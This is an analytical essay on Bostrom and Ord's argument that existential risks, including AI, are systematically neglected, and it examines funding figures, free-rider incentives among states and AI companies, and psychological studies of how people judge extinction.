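# Bostrom and Ord on why humanity neglects existential risks, including AI

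## What Bostrom and Ord claim, and how to measure neglect

An existential risk is a risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its long-term potential. The usual man-made examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence, and the usual natural one is a large asteroid. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord hold that humanity gives these risks far too little attention. They think this neglect is systematic, because markets, governments and whole generations have weak incentives to act, and because people are bad at judging vast or unprecedented events. This section sets out their claims and how one could tell whether a risk gets too little attention.

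### The three texts

Bostrom (2002) introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks*, a paper for the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, to mark off a class of dangers that ordinary risk management cannot handle. He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and called a risk existential if it was both global and terminal. His definition covers any outcome that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Much of the paper lists ways this might happen, with the sudden extinction scenarios ranked roughly by likelihood. "Badly programmed superintelligence", in which people build a machine far cleverer than themselves and give it the wrong goals, is fourth among these, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that humanity lives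 in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off.

Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in the journal *Global Policy*, Bostrom (2013) kept nearly the same definition of existential risk but spelled out what can go wrong short of extinction. Humanity might survive but never reach technological maturity, reach it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. Bostrom concluded that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should make reducing existential risk a dominant aim.

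Ord wrote *The Precipice* (2020) for the general public. He defines existential risks as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", including a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a dystopia with no way out. His earlier work was on global health and poverty, and he says he turned to existential risk reluctantly, after concluding that it was just as urgent and "even more neglected". One of his main aims in the book was to end that neglect.

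The definitions differ at the edges, but all three exclude disasters from which humanity would recover, such as a conventional world war or a dark age that ends. They also include outcomes that few people would call extinction. On Bostrom's account in *Existential Risks*, a civilisation that gave up on technology for good would already have suffered an existential disaster. Work to prevent a permanent world dictatorship counts too. Any total for spending on existential risk therefore depends on which work is included, and counting only work labelled "existential risk" will give a lower total than counting all work that bears on the danger.

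### What a claim of neglect has to compare

A problem is neglected if it gets less attention or money than its probability, its stakes and the scope for improvement justify. A small budget alone does not show neglect, because the problem may be unlikely, minor or hopeless, or a little money may already have dealt with most of it.

Bostrom gave the main parts of a measure of neglect in 2002, when he wrote that a risk is more serious if its probability is substantial and if human action can change that probability. Let p(s) be the probability of catastrophe when the world spends s on preventing it, and let L be the size of the loss. One more dollar then prevents an expected loss of −p′(s) × L, where p′(s) is the rate at which the probability changes as spending rises. The problem is neglected if that product is larger than the good the same dollar would do in its best other use. Showing that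 a risk is neglected therefore requires a probability, a size of loss, and an estimate of what extra effort would achieve. Current spending matters only because it affects that last estimate, since the first dollars usually achieve more than later ones.

Bostrom and Ord both present their probabilities of existential disaster as judgments. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance below 25 percent, though he added that even 1 percent would deserve very serious attention. By 2013 he was reporting 10 to 20 percent for this century as typical among people who had looked into it. Ord puts the chance over the next hundred years at about one in six. He explained this figure in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He also broke down his 10 percent for AI: roughly an even chance that people build something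 more intelligent than humanity this century, times a one-in-five chance that they lose control of the future if they do. Critics dispute all of these numbers.

The size of the loss can change the answer even more. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom assumes that the Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, which comes to at least 10^16 lives of normal length. Cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. If we count only the seven billion people alive when Ord wrote, the same cut would save 70. If the cut cost $1 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, each life would cost $10 on the first count and about $14 million on the second. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the danger and the remedy but disagree about whether the world neglects it, because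 only one of them counts future lives.

Bostrom's calculation leaves out the third ingredient, which is how much another million dollars or another hundred researchers would lower the probability. He warns that new research money could drift towards minor risks that established disciplines find easy to study, and away from harder subjects such as machine superintelligence. Spending can therefore grow without reducing the neglect. He also thinks that clumsy attempts at precaution, such as oppressive security bureaucracies or aggression in the name of safety, could raise existential risk on balance.

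Ord imagines that astronomers find an asteroid with a more than 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity later this century. Hardly anyone would argue about whether to build a defence. He infers that most people who ignore existential risks do not believe in them, and that few are indifferent to the end of humanity. That seems right, and it means that low spending is neglect only if the disbelief is mistaken. Comparing budgets cannot settle whether it is, because low spending would be roughly appropriate if the disbelief were well founded.

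### The causes they propose

The explanations overlap between the texts without matching exactly. The years show where each one appears.

- Trial and error does not work, because nobody gets to learn from the first failure (2002, 2013, 2020).
- Neither evolution nor culture has given people ways of coping with such risks (2002).
- Protection is a global public good, meaning that it benefits everyone in the world, nobody can be shut out, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Each party can therefore leave the cost to the rest (2002, 2013, 2020).
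- Most of those who stand to gain are not born yet (2013, 2020; the 2002 paper says only that the harm is larger once their welfare counts).
- Scope neglect: concern fails to grow in proportion to the size of a harm (2013, 2020).
- The risks, or the ideas needed to study them, are new (2002, 2013, 2020).
- People dislike thinking about a depressing subject (2002).

Ord also cites politicians' short time horizons and the habit of judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind. In both papers, Bostrom adds that the subject is speculative and falls between academic disciplines.

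In 2002, Bostrom used only three points on the list to explain the scarcity of research: the technologies are new, the subject is awkward and people are averse to gloom. He qualified each with "may". In the same paper, he used the points about trial and error and public goods to explain why existing institutions will cope badly, which is a slightly different claim. In 2013, he wrote that there was perhaps little need to think about existential risk before the atomic bomb, because people could do almost nothing about natural risks. By the definition used here, earlier centuries' failure to discuss existential risk was therefore mostly not neglect.

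### The original evidence

Bostrom's first piece of evidence was a half-joking remark in 2002 that scholars had produced more work on the habits of the dung fly than on existential risks. In 2013 he replaced it with a chart of how many academic papers on various topics Scopus, a large database of scholarly publications, held in August 2012. He found it striking how little attention existential risk got compared with topics he considered less important.

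Such counts include only work that carries a particular label. Bostrom acknowledges in a note to the 2013 paper that studies of existential risk as such are rare, but that a great deal of academic literature bears on individual risks. In 2002 he had called the reduction of nuclear danger a well-recognised priority with a vast literature, to which he had nothing to add. So the dung fly remark can be true while thousands of people study nuclear weapons, epidemics and the climate. The counts support a narrower claim, that in 2002 and 2012 very few scholars studied the end of humanity as a single subject and compared the ways it could happen. This gap is smaller than the joke implies, but it matters because nobody can set priorities among risks without comparing them.

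Ord prefers to measure neglect by spending. He writes that the international body that upholds the ban on biological weapons has a budget of $1.4 million a year, less than an average McDonald's restaurant, which costs about $2.8 million to run. Wiblin and colleagues add that the body has four employees. For AI, Ord compares the tens of millions of dollars spent on reducing existential risk with the billions spent on making the systems more capable. He is also confident that humanity spends more on ice cream, a market of about $60 billion in 2018, than on making sure that its own technologies do not destroy it. Ord opened a seminar at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, with a version of this comparison, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

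The ice cream comparison is the least informative of the three. Ice cream sales measure what people spend on their own pleasure, not how much another dollar would reduce existential risk. If spending on existential risk reached $61 billion, the problem might still be neglected, or most of the money might be wasted. A small budget can also be sensible, as with asteroids. Bostrom lists them among the lesser risks that fairly cheap measures can counter, and once astronomers have mapped the dangerous objects, there is less for further money to do. Ord says that the right amount to spend on existential risk is open to debate, and he offers ice cream spending only as a level to exceed first.

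The figure for biological weapons is better evidence of neglect, although it covers only the office that serves one treaty. Governments also spend money on public health and on defence against germ weapons, and Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that the measures which contain ordinary epidemics would also reduce the risk from the worst ones. Still, four staff is very few for a worldwide ban. It is at least plausible that the next million dollars would achieve a lot in an office that small, and a claim of neglect needs that kind of evidence.

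The AI comparison is more informative than the other two because both sums are spent on the same technology, and one helps create the danger that the other is meant to reduce. It still does not show what the ratio should be. The two sums need not be equal, just as engineers spend less on brakes than on the rest of the car.

Two less famous examples from the same pages of Ord's book are arguably his strongest. He says that since 1991 researchers have only twice published climate models of a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, although the two countries can launch hundreds of missiles within minutes. And hardly anyone in climate science, a well-funded and well-staffed field, studies warming of more than 6°C. Both examples compare the worst cases of a danger with milder cases of the same danger. The methods and specialists already exist, and one more study would be cheap,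 so intractability does not easily explain why the worst cases get so little research.

### How the figures have moved

Research has grown a great deal since Bostrom counted papers. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for every document that mentions "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". "Global catastrophic risk" commonly means a risk of killing a significant fraction of humanity or badly damaging well-being worldwide. They found 3,437 documents. Output rose from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, or roughly 23 percent a year.

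Like Bostrom's count, this one misses work that doesn't use the search terms, and Jehn and colleagues say that the relevant literature is much larger than what such a search finds. The count also picks up unrelated work, because "existential risk" has other meanings. They had to discard eleven groups of documents, some about the illnesses of individual patients, and the yearly totals still include unrelated documents and passing mentions. The trend looks sound, though, since a separate bibliography that researchers tagged by hand shows the same rise. Even so, 150 documents a year is about one every two and a half days worldwide, and a small set of authors, mostly in the United States and Britain, writes many of them.

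Estimates of how many people work on AI safety are more reliable than estimates of spending, though neither is very reliable. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources*, a page from January 2026 whose summary was written by a language model, gives about 1,100 full-time researchers, 600 on technical problems and 500 on governance, up from about 400 in 2022. That implies growth of about 40 percent a year, but the page also puts the field's growth at 21 to 24 percent a year, so part of the increase probably comes from a more thorough search for organisations. The count covers groups that call themselves AI safety organisations and misses many people elsewhere. *Safety Research & Resources* also cites an estimate from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, of "several thousand people" once researchers in universities and the large AI companies are included.

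Longterm Wiki puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110 million to $130 million in 2024, and its broader estimate for safety research is $150 million to $400 million a year. Safety funding has grown several times over since Ord put it at tens of millions. The wiki also claims that capability work gets 10,000 times as much. That ratio cannot be right as stated, because it would put capability spending at $1.5 trillion to $4 trillion a year, the output of a large national economy. Either the ratio counts far more than AI development, or it is too high by a factor of 10 or 100.

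Ord's figures are a better starting point. He compares tens of millions of dollars for safety with billions for capabilities, a ratio of very roughly one to a hundred. If that ratio still held, today's safety spending would correspond to $15 billion to $40 billion for capabilities, and the large technology companies now spend far more than that on AI data centres alone. Much of that computing serves paying customers rather than building stronger systems, so a clean comparison is impossible. But we would have to exclude a very large share of the spending to bring the total into that range. More people and money go into AI safety than when Ord wrote, but safety spending has most likely fallen relative to what the industry spends on AI.

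## Do the incentives of markets, states and generations explain the neglect?

Protection from existential risk is a global public good, so whoever pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit. Bostrom and Ord start with one buyer in a market, then extend the argument to a state, all states, and finally all generations.

### From one buyer to all generations

If a company offered to build a system for deflecting asteroids and asked the public to subscribe, few people would, since the system would protect them whether or not they subscribed. Ord's example is clean air, which markets undersupply for the same reason. Governments usually solve this problem by taxing everyone, which works if the people who benefit live in the country that pays.

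When a country reduces existential risk, most of the people who benefit live elsewhere. A government that cares only about its own citizens will pay for a protective measure alone only if their share of the benefit is greater than the full cost. Ord sets that share at roughly the country's share of world population, which is 1/100 for Britain, 1/50 for Russia, 1/20 for the United States and 1/5 for China. Britain would therefore act alone only if the worldwide benefit were more than 100 times the cost, Russia only if it were more than 50 times, the United States 20 times and China 5 times. If a measure's worldwide benefit were 15 times its cost, it would be well worth funding for the world as a whole, but of these four countries only China would have reason to fund it alone.

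For the same reason, countries create too much risk. If Britain backs a dangerous technology, it may keep most of the profit or military advantage, while its citizens bear about 1 percent of the expected harm. Ord notes that the problem gets worse if individuals or small groups can create such risks, because their share of the harm is even smaller.

All states acting together could count the whole of B and share the cost. But each has reason to hold back and hope the others will pay, and Ord points out that no international body is strong enough to prevent this.

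Even if states overcame that problem, they would still leave out future generations. Bostrom argued in 2013 that a world state would capture only a small fraction of the benefit of reducing existential risk, because most of it goes to people who do not exist yet. On his figure of 10^16 future lives, the eight billion people alive today make up less than a millionth of the beneficiaries. Future people would happily pay for their protection, he wrote, but they have no way to make the trade. Economists call this an intergenerational externality, a cost or benefit of today's choices that falls on people not yet born, who cannot vote or bargain. Unlike the earlier steps in the argument, this one needs the moral premise that people lose something if they never come to exist. Otherwise, extinction does them no harm for states to leave out.

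Ord adds political reasons for the neglect. Politicians and officials focus on the next election and the latest news, and they are seldom punished for postponing a problem that will outlast their term. A determined group of voters can change that, but such groups form most easily when the benefits go to a few people, and protection from extinction benefits everyone. When Ord raised the subject with senior politicians and civil servants, a common reaction was deep concern, along with a feeling that the matter was above their level of responsibility. He doesn't think these obstacles are permanent, since campaigners against slavery and for the environment won political support for causes that mainly helped others.

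### What national self-interest would already pay for

The rule shows when a state will refuse to act alone, but B may be so large that even a twentieth of it exceeds the cost. A measure that cuts the chance that everyone dies by 1 in 10,000 would save an expected 34,000 lives in the United States, which has 340 million people. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, based on what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The measure is therefore worth about $340 billion to the United States, even if its government ignores every foreigner and future person. Free riding cannot explain why the government would reject the measure if it cost $50 billion.

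In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley work out a case of this kind in detail. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they consider the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Their package for the United States includes vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

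A catastrophe of this size would kill at least five people in nine, so the package saves an expected 181,500 American lives. Using cautious assumptions, Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million and discount the benefit by 7 percent a year, as if all of it arrived at the end of the decade. The benefit is still worth $646 billion, and about 80 percent of it goes to Americans who are already alive.

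The 0.1-point figure is a judgment, and the result depends heavily on it. The calculation also treats the package as a single purchase, although some parts may be excellent value and others a waste. In Shulman and Thornley's breakdown, about $300 billion of the cost is for biological defences and at most $10 billion is for AI. On their cautious values, the AI money would pay for itself if it cut the risk of catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000. The case for the pandemic measures does not depend on the risk of extinction. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than those measures cost each year.

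The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked the question for AI alone. His model has one representative person, who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction, and who gives no weight to future generations. At the best level of spending, another dollar of safety does exactly as much good as another dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges that condition as follows:

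safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million comes to about 180 years for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the product of all three is 1.8 percent.

Jones's full baseline is less cautious. It assumes a 1 percent risk over ten years, of which spending could remove at most half, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and in about two-thirds of the runs it was at least 1 percent, which Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts at more than $310 billion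 a year. But in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money could do little about it. Jones had to choose the ranges himself, since nobody has measured how much each dollar spent reduces the risk.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) found that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 percent of consumption each year to avoid even a risk of about 1 percent. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their comparison assumes that the planner pays for complete safety, so it shows only how much that safety is worth. To conclude that the world underinvests, they also need a premise about how much safety money can buy.

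### What free riding still explains

If the disputed probabilities behind these calculations are even roughly right, a government that counted only American lives would spend far more on biosecurity than the roughly $3 billion that Shulman and Thornley say the United States spent in 2019. In that case, free riding between countries cannot be the main reason why the United States spends so little.

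Part of the answer is that the same problem exists inside each country. As Shulman and Thornley point out, many people would benefit from a safer world, but few have an interest in working for one, because anyone who does so bears much of the burden and gets very little of the benefit. Andrew Leigh, an economist and assistant minister in the Australian government, discusses politicians' weak incentives in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). A single voter gains almost nothing by studying the subject. The public can see a government respond to a crisis, but a government has nothing to show for a disaster it prevents.

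A defender of Bostrom and Ord can reply that states seldom decide by cost-benefit analysis. American agencies have had to apply it to major regulations since the Reagan administration, but nobody has to calculate the value of a programme that no official has proposed. The reply is fair, but it makes the explanation more political than economic. If a government has never compared its share of the benefit (sB) with the cost (C), the reason it fails to act isn't that other countries would get most of the benefit.

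Free riding between countries explains more when a measure is very expensive. Shulman and Thornley imagine one that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost. Free riding also explains more about smaller and poorer countries. Britain has about a fifth of the American population, and its officials value a statistical life at around £2 million. The measure worth $340 billion to the United States would be worth only about £14 billion to Britain, and most countries are closer to Britain's position than to America's.

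Leaving out future generations may also matter less than Bostrom's numbers suggest. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government which paid only for what its living citizens want would remove almost as much existential risk as one that gave enormous weight to future people. Both governments would fund the best measures, and further spending would achieve less and less. A programme that halves a 1 percent risk removes half a percentage point, and a second that halves the remaining risk removes only a quarter of a point. The argument is plausible, though their numbers are only illustrative. The clearest exception is a refuge from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. It would save very few people alive today, so a government that considers only its living citizens has little reason to build one.

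### Protection that one country can buy, and restraint that one can break

So far the argument has assumed that a country can buy protection if it is willing to pay. That is true of only some global public goods. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts these goods by whose efforts determine the outcome. A single country or a small group can supply some of them for everyone. Others depend on the country that does least, as with eradicating a disease, or on everyone's combined efforts, as with cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Still others require countries to refrain from doing something.

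One country can supply asteroid defence, Bostrom's example of a cheap remedy, and NASA has paid for most of the search for dangerous asteroids. Other countries free ride on that work, but this does no harm because the United States has enough reason to do it alone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows that self-interest can also motivate a larger effort. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes much of its success to American calculations that cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals would benefit the United States even if it acted alone, and more if others joined.

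Restraint in building dangerous AI is different, because a country that holds back gives up profits and perhaps military power, and it gains little safety if a rival builds the same system. Bostrom saw this problem in 2002, when he asked how much safety most countries would gain by banning a destructive form of nanotechnology if a few less scrupulous ones went ahead. The United States cannot solve it with a large budget, because it can pay for its own research but cannot buy China's restraint in the same way. The calculations of Jones and of Shulman and Thornley support more spending on safety research, but they do not show that a country would gain by slowing down alone. Bostrom and Ord's explanation remains strong for restraint even if every government calculates perfectly.

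### The case of AI companies

Leigh applies the argument to companies. He treats the risk of extinction as depending on the world's stock of dangerous capability and its stock of defences. A company that builds a more capable model can sell it. If it finds a better way to test or control models, much of the benefit goes to rivals and future people, and the company can charge them for very little of that benefit. Leigh concludes that companies left to themselves will invest too much in capability and too little in defence.

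Companies do have private reasons for some safety work. Customers want models that follow instructions and keep data secret, and a public failure costs sales. Leigh's argument is most convincing for dangers that customers would not notice until too late. The law usually deals with such spillovers by making a company pay for the harm it causes, but that would not work here either, because a company can lose no more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

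Competition makes this worse. Jones compares the AI companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. Gilson reports that Jones imagines each company reasoning that slowing down alone would change nothing, and that it may at least be safer than its rivals. Shulman and Thornley add that the developers who most underestimate a danger are the most likely to go ahead, so other developers' caution offers limited protection.

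Jones suggests taxing the chips that run AI and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would help pay for defences, but it would not by itself stop the race. An agreement between the companies to slow down would be more direct, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Such an agreement might therefore need a government's permission, and it would not bind foreign companies that didn't join.

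### Would people pay for later generations?

The last step of the argument assumes that people will give up little for those who can never repay them. Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested this with an online game in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). Five players shared a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. If they took half or less in total, the pool refilled for the next group of five. If they took more, all later groups got nothing. Players earned nothing by holding back, and later groups could neither reward nor punish them.

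*The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) reports that when players decided individually, the pool survived for a second group in 22 percent of cases, for a third in 11 percent and for a fourth in none. A minority who took far more than their share caused most of the depletion. Hauser and colleagues then had groups vote on how much each member could take, with the median vote binding everyone, and the pools consistently survived. The vote restrained the heavy takers and reassured players who were willing to hold back only if others did too. Voting failed when the result did not bind the whole group.

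Lohse and Waichman ran a similar game in a laboratory, with groups of three and €10 for each player. A group had to give up €15 in total for the next group to receive anything. Five of 17 sequences reached the second group, two reached the third and none reached the fourth. In another version, players could pay to reduce the earnings of others in their own group. They chose this form of punishment because it needs no central authority, and countries have none to enforce a vote among them. Ten of 18 sequences in this version reached the second group and three reached the fourth. The numbers are small, but punishment seems to have helped without solving the problem.

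These experiments count against the simplest version of the argument about generations. Most players were willing to give up money for strangers who came after them, and many groups failed because a few members were not. A democracy can bind its own citizens, so there is some reason to expect it to protect future people if enough voters want that. No comparable vote binds all countries, so at the international level the results support Ord's pessimism. But the players knew exactly how much restraint would save the next group. Voters have no such certainty about existential risk, and those who doubt the danger is real will see little reason to make sacrifices.

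## Do people underrate risks that are unprecedented, vast or new?

Psychology could lead people to neglect extinction in at least three ways. They might underestimate how likely it is, accept that it could happen but care too little about how much would be lost, or not be in the habit of thinking about it. Bostrom and Ord draw on all three ideas, and each needs its own evidence. For example, if a survey found that people give realistic odds of extinction, we still wouldn't know how much they care about it.

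### Lack of precedent

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. It works fairly well for common dangers, because frequent events leave more memories, but it misleads people when some dangers get more attention than others. In 1979 Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic found that people's errors in estimating how often various causes of death occur closely matched the slant of coverage in two newspapers, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. This doesn't prove that the newspapers caused the errors, since murders and accidents may be more memorable than diseases.

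Ord applies the heuristic to existential risk. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so no example comes to mind, and people find it hard to believe in such a danger until they see it happen. With most dangers, this only delays the response, but by the time people saw an existential catastrophe, it would be too late to do anything.

Bostrom argued that humanity cannot learn to cope with existential disasters by trial and error, the way societies learned to cope with earthquakes, smallpox and industrial accidents. This does not show that people underrate the risk, because even a society with perfectly accurate beliefs would have to act before the first existential disaster. Bostrom wrote that humanity's fear response is probably "ill calibrated", and without feedback, fear can be too strong as easily as too weak.

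Surveys give little support to the idea that people underestimate the chance of extinction. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans and 143 people in China how likely humanity is to go extinct within about a century. The median answer was 5 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China, a difference that could be due to chance. About three-quarters of each group said at least 1 percent. The American median was close to the 6 percent median in a separate survey of 80 specialists. These results fit poorly with Ord's inference that most people who ignore existential risks do not believe in them.

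The answers may not reflect firm beliefs, though. Few people have thought about the probability of extinction before, and people are unlikely to give answers like one in 10,000 on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. In an earlier study, only 3.1 percent of participants expected extinction within a century. Coleman and colleagues also gave some people a 10 to 15 minute lesson on weighing probabilities against stakes. The median estimate was 5 percent among people who took the lesson and 12 percent among those who did not. Still, if people dismissed extinction because they could think of no examples, we would expect most answers to be near zero, and they were not.

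Covid-19 is another test, because it gave everyone a vivid memory of a pandemic. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord called it a warning shot that made global catastrophes easier to believe in. Many biosecurity specialists expected governments to overspend on preparations for a few years and then lose interest. Ord said that even the overspending never came, and that spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. Lack of precedent cannot explain that, though a defender of the explanation could reply that Covid-19 was the wrong kind of precedent, since it taught people that humanity survives pandemics.

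Concern about AI rose without any disaster. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of the methods behind modern AI, had publicly warned about the technology. By then 28 countries and the European Union had also signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit on AI risk in Britain. Perhaps talking with a fluent machine made the danger easy to imagine. If so, people can take a catastrophe seriously before seeing one, because a demonstration of the technology can partly substitute for a precedent.

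### Scope neglect

Someone who believes in a danger may still fail to grasp its size, a bias called scope neglect. Ord's example is nuclear war, which people tend to treat as a single kind of disaster. A war between countries with a handful of weapons might kill millions of people, while one with thousands of weapons might kill a thousand times as many and destroy humanity's future.

In 2013 Bostrom quoted a stronger claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky thought that the idea of extinction changes how people think, so that someone who would never hurt a child starts to wonder whether humanity deserves to survive. Surveys suggest that few people favor extinction. Only about 7 percent of the American and 9 percent of the Chinese participants surveyed by Coleman and colleagues said that extinction within a century would be good, though between a fifth and just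 over a quarter called it neither good nor bad.

In the best-known experiment on scope neglect, in the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers at two malls what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Some shoppers read that 2,000 birds died each year, others 20,000 or 200,000. Howdle (2022), in *Nuclear War and Scope Neglect*, gives their answers as $80, $78 and $88. Shoppers would therefore pay 4 cents a bird for the smallest number and less than a twentieth of a cent a bird for the largest.

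Economists have argued about such results ever since, partly because surveys of what people would pay for things without a market price can help set the damages for an oil spill. Desvousges and another economist, Jerry Hausman, were among the experts who testified for oil and chemical companies when an American government panel examined these surveys.

On the other side, Richard Carson reviewed the formal tests of scope neglect in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*. He and his colleagues published two large studies in 1994 that used face-to-face interviews and extensive visual aids, and both found that people would pay more for a larger benefit. Smith and Osborne (1996), in *Do contingent valuation estimates pass a "scope" test?*, showed that the verdict depends heavily on assumptions about how people's willingness to pay should behave. The dispute continues. Hausman wrote in 2012 that people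 "invent their answers on the fly", and the OECD lists three published replies.

People often seem to respond to size if the survey is good enough. That does not refute Ord, because a survey passes the usual test if people will pay more for a larger benefit, and Ord's complaint is that concern does not grow in proportion. But proportion is a strange standard for household payments. To meet it, the shoppers who read about 200,000 birds would have had to offer $8,000 each. Limited budgets would keep offers from rising that much even if people understood the numbers perfectly. The bird study is therefore weak evidence about how a government would treat a danger to everyone.

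### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

Ord's mentor, the philosopher Derek Parfit, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because humanity could recover from the first but would lose its whole future in the second.

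Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of this question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the smaller death toll to 80 percent, to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which was greater, the step from no catastrophe to 80 percent dead or the step from 80 to 100 percent. The researchers counted those who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

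They also tried four variations. In one, zebras replaced humans, and in another, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. In the third, they reminded participants that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. In the last, they told participants that humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness if it survived.

| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | Found extinction uniquely bad, United States |
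|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Promise of a near-perfect future | 77% | 67% |

Howdle suggests that scope neglect explains the majority's answer to the unprompted question. But we would expect the same answer from someone who counts deaths correctly, because in a world of eight billion people, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills another 1.6 billion. Parfit's answer requires the further premise that the loss of future generations matters a great deal, and people can reject that premise without making a mistake about size.

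Some participants had probably not thought about the future, since the share who agreed with Parfit doubled after a short reminder. Even after the reminder, only half of the British group and 39 percent of the American group agreed with him, so Howdle overstates the result when he writes that most people do once reminded. The reminder also hinted at the answer the researchers had in mind. Promising participants a near-perfect future had a larger effect, but as well as correcting an oversight, it gave them a reason to value the future that they may not have had before. A separate sample of 183 Americans expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

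Schubert and colleagues also asked people who named existential risk as their most important cause the unprompted question. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom and Ord share that view, so part of what they call neglect is a moral disagreement with most of the public, which a better understanding of large numbers would not remove.

### Where extinction ranks

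People give preventing extinction a high priority when asked about it alone, but a lower one when they compare it with other issues. When Coleman and colleagues asked their first American sample whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society, 63 percent agreed. In March 2024 they asked 251 other Americans to rank eight issues, and extinction came sixth. Healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order ranked higher, and only transport and car crashes ranked lower.

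Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to deserve top priority. The median answer was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China. Both figures are far above the 10 percent in Ord's asteroid example, though a society can build a defence without making it the top priority.

Two experiments tried to change these judgments. In one, with 1,000 Americans, half of the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. They said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority, then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5 percent, compared with 20 percent for the other half, so the comparison apparently made the difference in size clearer. But when participants divided limited resources between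 preventing extinction and everyday issues such as healthcare, those who had considered the city first gave extinction hardly any more priority than the other half did.

The other experiment used the short lesson on probabilities and stakes. Most people learned the method, with 85 percent getting at least two of three practice problems right, but their priorities did not change. If people neglected extinction only because they could not weigh a small probability against a huge loss, the lesson should have had some effect.

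Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own averages give some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 (everyday issues) to +3 (preventing extinction), the group without the city question averaged +0.54, while the group without the lesson averaged −0.68. The groups were different people, but both were American, and the studies took place only two months apart. The first group had just imagined a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened. It seems at least as likely that people have no settled view and that their answers depend on what they have just been thinking about.

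### Unfamiliarity

People may lack a settled view of existential risk because the subject is new. Ord argues that moral and political traditions developed over thousands of years around older problems, and that existential risk is too new to have become part of them. He begins his history of concern about it in 1945. Three days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell began an essay on what nuclear weapons meant for humanity's future. Scientists who had worked on the bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Albert Einstein joined Russell in a manifesto warning that nuclear war could end the human race.

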